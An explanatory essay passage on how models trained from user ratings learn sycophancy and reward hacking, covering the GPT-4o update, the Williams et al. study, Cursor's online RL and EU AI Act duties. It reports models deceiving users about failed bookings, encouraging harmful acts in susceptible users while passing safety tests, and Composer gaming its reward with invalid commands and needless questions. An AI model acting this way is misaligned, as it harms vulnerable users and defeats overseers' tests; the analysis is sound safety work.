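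OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and A/B test results are good. This last commitment matters most because the company had a warning in April but no rule requiring it to act. In some cases, it will also let volunteers try a version early. Volunteers are probably more confident and experienced than the average user, so they may not notice harm to people in distress.

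### How training comes to favour flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of improving their answers. This requires no intention on anyone's part. Suppose a developer combines two scores:

r = (1 − w) · q + w · a

Here q is the score from the main reward signal, a is user approval and w is the weight on approval. A user asks about investing all their savings in a weak business plan. A candid answer has q = 0.8 and a = 0.6, while a flattering one has q = 0.5 and a = 0.9. The candid answer gets the higher reward when w is below 0.5.

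Suppose w starts at 0.40 and two planned changes each raise it by 0.06. With either change alone, w is 0.46, and the candid answer scores 0.708 against 0.684 for the flattering one. With both changes, w is 0.52, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.708 against 0.696. This is one way changes that pass their tests separately can cause trouble together, as OpenAI believes happened in April.

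Approval can differ from quality for several reasons. People enjoy hearing that they are right, and they usually rate an answer before its consequences are known. They may not see everything the software did, such as an error in a booking system. Some may rate dishonestly, like the attacker in the "LLM Hypnosis" study.

### Harm to a small group of susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and collected new conversations with the updated model.

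At first all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted approval for it |
| Bookings with a tool that always failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
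| Advice on trying something risky | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing susceptible users with others who rewarded sensible advice. The model received notes describing each user as easily influenced or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving the others appropriate advice.

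A model trained on user ratings can learn to harm susceptible users even when they are a small minority. Suppose they rate a harmful answer 9 and a sensible one 5, while everyone else rates the harmful answer 2 and the sensible one 8. If the model had to treat all users alike, harmful answers would raise the average rating only if more than 60% of users were susceptible. If it can tell users apart, giving harmful answers only to susceptible users raises the average however few they are. With 2% susceptible, the average rises from 7.94 to 8.02, which a developer would see as a slight improvement.

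Removing the notes about personality would not solve the problem. In one variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red even faster than it had learned to target the gullible. In another variant, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, so mistaken targeting also harmed people outside the susceptible group.

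Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed conventional safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model scored better on standard safety tests. A developer relying on those tests would have believed the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes and instead steered users away from booking. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, although its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed the worst conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful answers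 from the borderline ones that remained.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the damage. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a certain kind of user, except that no attacker planted it.

These experiments show that targeting can emerge, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible, and they saw little sign that smaller groups would be safer. The simulations were partly artificial, since the booking tool never worked and the risky activities always turned out well for the user. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful in the same settings. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in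 which models learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. Five months later, the GPT-4o update made a widely used model too agreeable, but OpenAI did not report that the model treated susceptible users differently.

### Cursor's autocomplete model

Programmers give clearer feedback than people who want advice, because code either works or it doesn't. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the user accepts or ignores. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

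0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other details.

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change in the weights θ would change the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

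Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The average E must be taken over the current model's actions. After an update, the stored feedback describes the previous model, so Cursor must release the new one to collect suitable data. Releasing a version and gathering its feedback took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, with over 400 million requests a day. The training method therefore favours short intervals between releases, which leave little time for testing.

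The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement is smaller than the two percentages may suggest. For example, if users previously accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 253. The benefit would be about 210 fewer unwanted suggestions.

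GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the first version of its coding assistant, Copilot, aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code users keep, and reports a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters.

### Rewards without better work

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant decline. These tests work as an admission gate,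 though a much faster one than the compliance agent's gate described earlier.

Cursor, which sells the agent, reported that in A/B tests 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. It published these figures without margins of error or results for different kinds of user.

The reward had at least two flaws. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. With the rewards from the autocomplete example, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, which is worse than the zero from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

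The second flaw was harder to see. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary ones, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to detect in live training than in simulated training, because real users want to get things done and will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Both arguments hold for failures that users notice. A programmer soon sees when an agent stops editing, but may keep code with a security hole for years, and training would reward that code as a success. ChatGPT's users seemed to like the sycophantic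 version in the A/B test.

Pre-release tests may not fill this gap. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* acknowledges that existing benchmarks do a poor job of capturing a model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task. Composer's tendency to ask too many questions was a fault of this kind.

### Which systems change their weights

The table shows what changes in several systems discussed so far and in an open-source tool from RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*.

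| System | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Weights, for all users | Every 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025 |
| Cursor Composer | Weights, for users of its Auto mode | As often as every five hours in 2026 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Weights, for all users, and a memory for individual users | Five major weight updates in about a year; memory during use |
| RLinf's tool for coding agents | Weights | Continuously during training, with an A/B test before full release |
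| The bank-service agent tested by Tablan and colleagues | Memory only | After each conversation |

RLinf's tool is trained on whether users accept its suggestions, and its final A/B test also measures the acceptance rate. Like OpenAI's trial, the test can show that the training achieved its goal, but not whether the goal was flawed.

### Staged release and tests for susceptible users

In a staged release, a company gives an update to a small share of its users and waits before extending it. With 500 million weekly users, a 1% stage includes 5 million people. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 500 people at that stage and 50,000 after a full release. But the stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. OpenAI took two days to extend the April update to everyone, while the effects of bad advice about money or health may take months to appear.

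Frequent updates make long stages impractical, since at one version every five hours, a week-long stage would cover 33 versions. A company could instead keep a random group of users on an older version for several months and compare them with everyone else. This would also reveal a slow decline, like the bio-creep in medical devices, that comparisons between successive versions miss.

The comparison needs a measure other than immediate approval. For code, that could be the number of faults found months later. After the April update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which should help with advice people later regret. But someone who has become dependent on a flattering assistant may stay satisfied for a long time.

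Staged release and random checks are both poor at finding harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and one in 50 of their conversations concerns a subject on which the model would mislead them. Then 0.04% of all conversations would include a harmful answer, and a reviewer who read 1,000 conversations at random would have a 67% chance of finding no harmful answers.

A more direct test is to send the model the same request with different notes about the user, for example with and without signs of dependence, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues used such pairs to find the difference in treatment. The test works only if testers know which user characteristics matter, and the experiment with favourite colours shows that these can be arbitrary. Developers should therefore also examine the conversations used for training, especially highly rated ones on sensitive subjects.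 Outside evaluators usually cannot, because they have no access to those conversations.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier version stops a bad model from giving more bad answers, but it does not reverse what people have already done on the bad model's advice, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. A company could warn the users most likely to be affected, but it would have to search their private conversations to find them.

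Restoring the earlier weights also leaves the data in place. Users' ratings of the April version rewarded its agreeable answers, so OpenAI would have to keep them out of later training, as with poisoned data. Notes saved in an assistant's memory need separate treatment. If an assistant has recorded that a user has a brilliant business plan, the restored version may still treat it as brilliant.

With very frequent updates, a rollback can also discard useful learning. If Cursor discovered a flaw in its reward after three days, about 14 versions might have learned from it. Returning to the version before the flaw would also remove three days of real improvements. Correcting the reward and continuing from the current version would keep them, but Cursor would need to test whether the unwanted behaviour had disappeared. Code that the flawed versions wrote would stay in users' projects either way.

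### Duties under Article 55 and Article 15

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause significant harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing; to assess and reduce systemic risks; and to protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, after the GPT-4o update.

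A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Code requires every provider of such a model to assess four specific risks, including harmful manipulation. Providers must continue monitoring after release, take user feedback into account and involve independent evaluators. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model. The Code also mentions adaptive learning as a possible source of risk and staged release as a possible safeguard.

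It is less clear whether the Code covers a model that becomes manipulative by accident. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss harmful manipulation mainly as misuse, such as scams and disinformation campaigns. But the duty to assess systemic risks also extends beyond misuse, and it could cover accidental manipulation that affects enough people. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 had been susceptible to such manipulation, that would have been 10 million people worldwide. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and Williams and colleagues produced the same behaviour in small models.

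Article 55 also has no equivalent of Article 15's duty to address feedback loops. Nolte and colleagues find that Article 55 explicitly requires cybersecurity but not robustness against unintentional faults. A provider must therefore protect its model against people who deliberately corrupt the ratings, but has no explicit duty to keep the model stable when honest ratings make its behavior worse. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have neither a cybersecurity duty nor a robustness duty.

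Article 15 applies only if the model is part of a high-risk system, for example one that ranks job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if other material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An ordinary coding assistant or a chat service with consistent exclusions would probably fall outside Article 15.

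Even where Article 15 applies, Gardhouse and colleagues consider its sentence on feedback loops too narrow for agents, because it leaves out other failures, such as an agent pursuing its goal in ways nobody intended. Composer's broken commands were a failure of that kind. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that outside evaluations at fixed intervals are poorly suited to misuse that develops slowly. Such evaluations are also poorly suited to models that change every few hours, since each evaluation examines only one of many versions.
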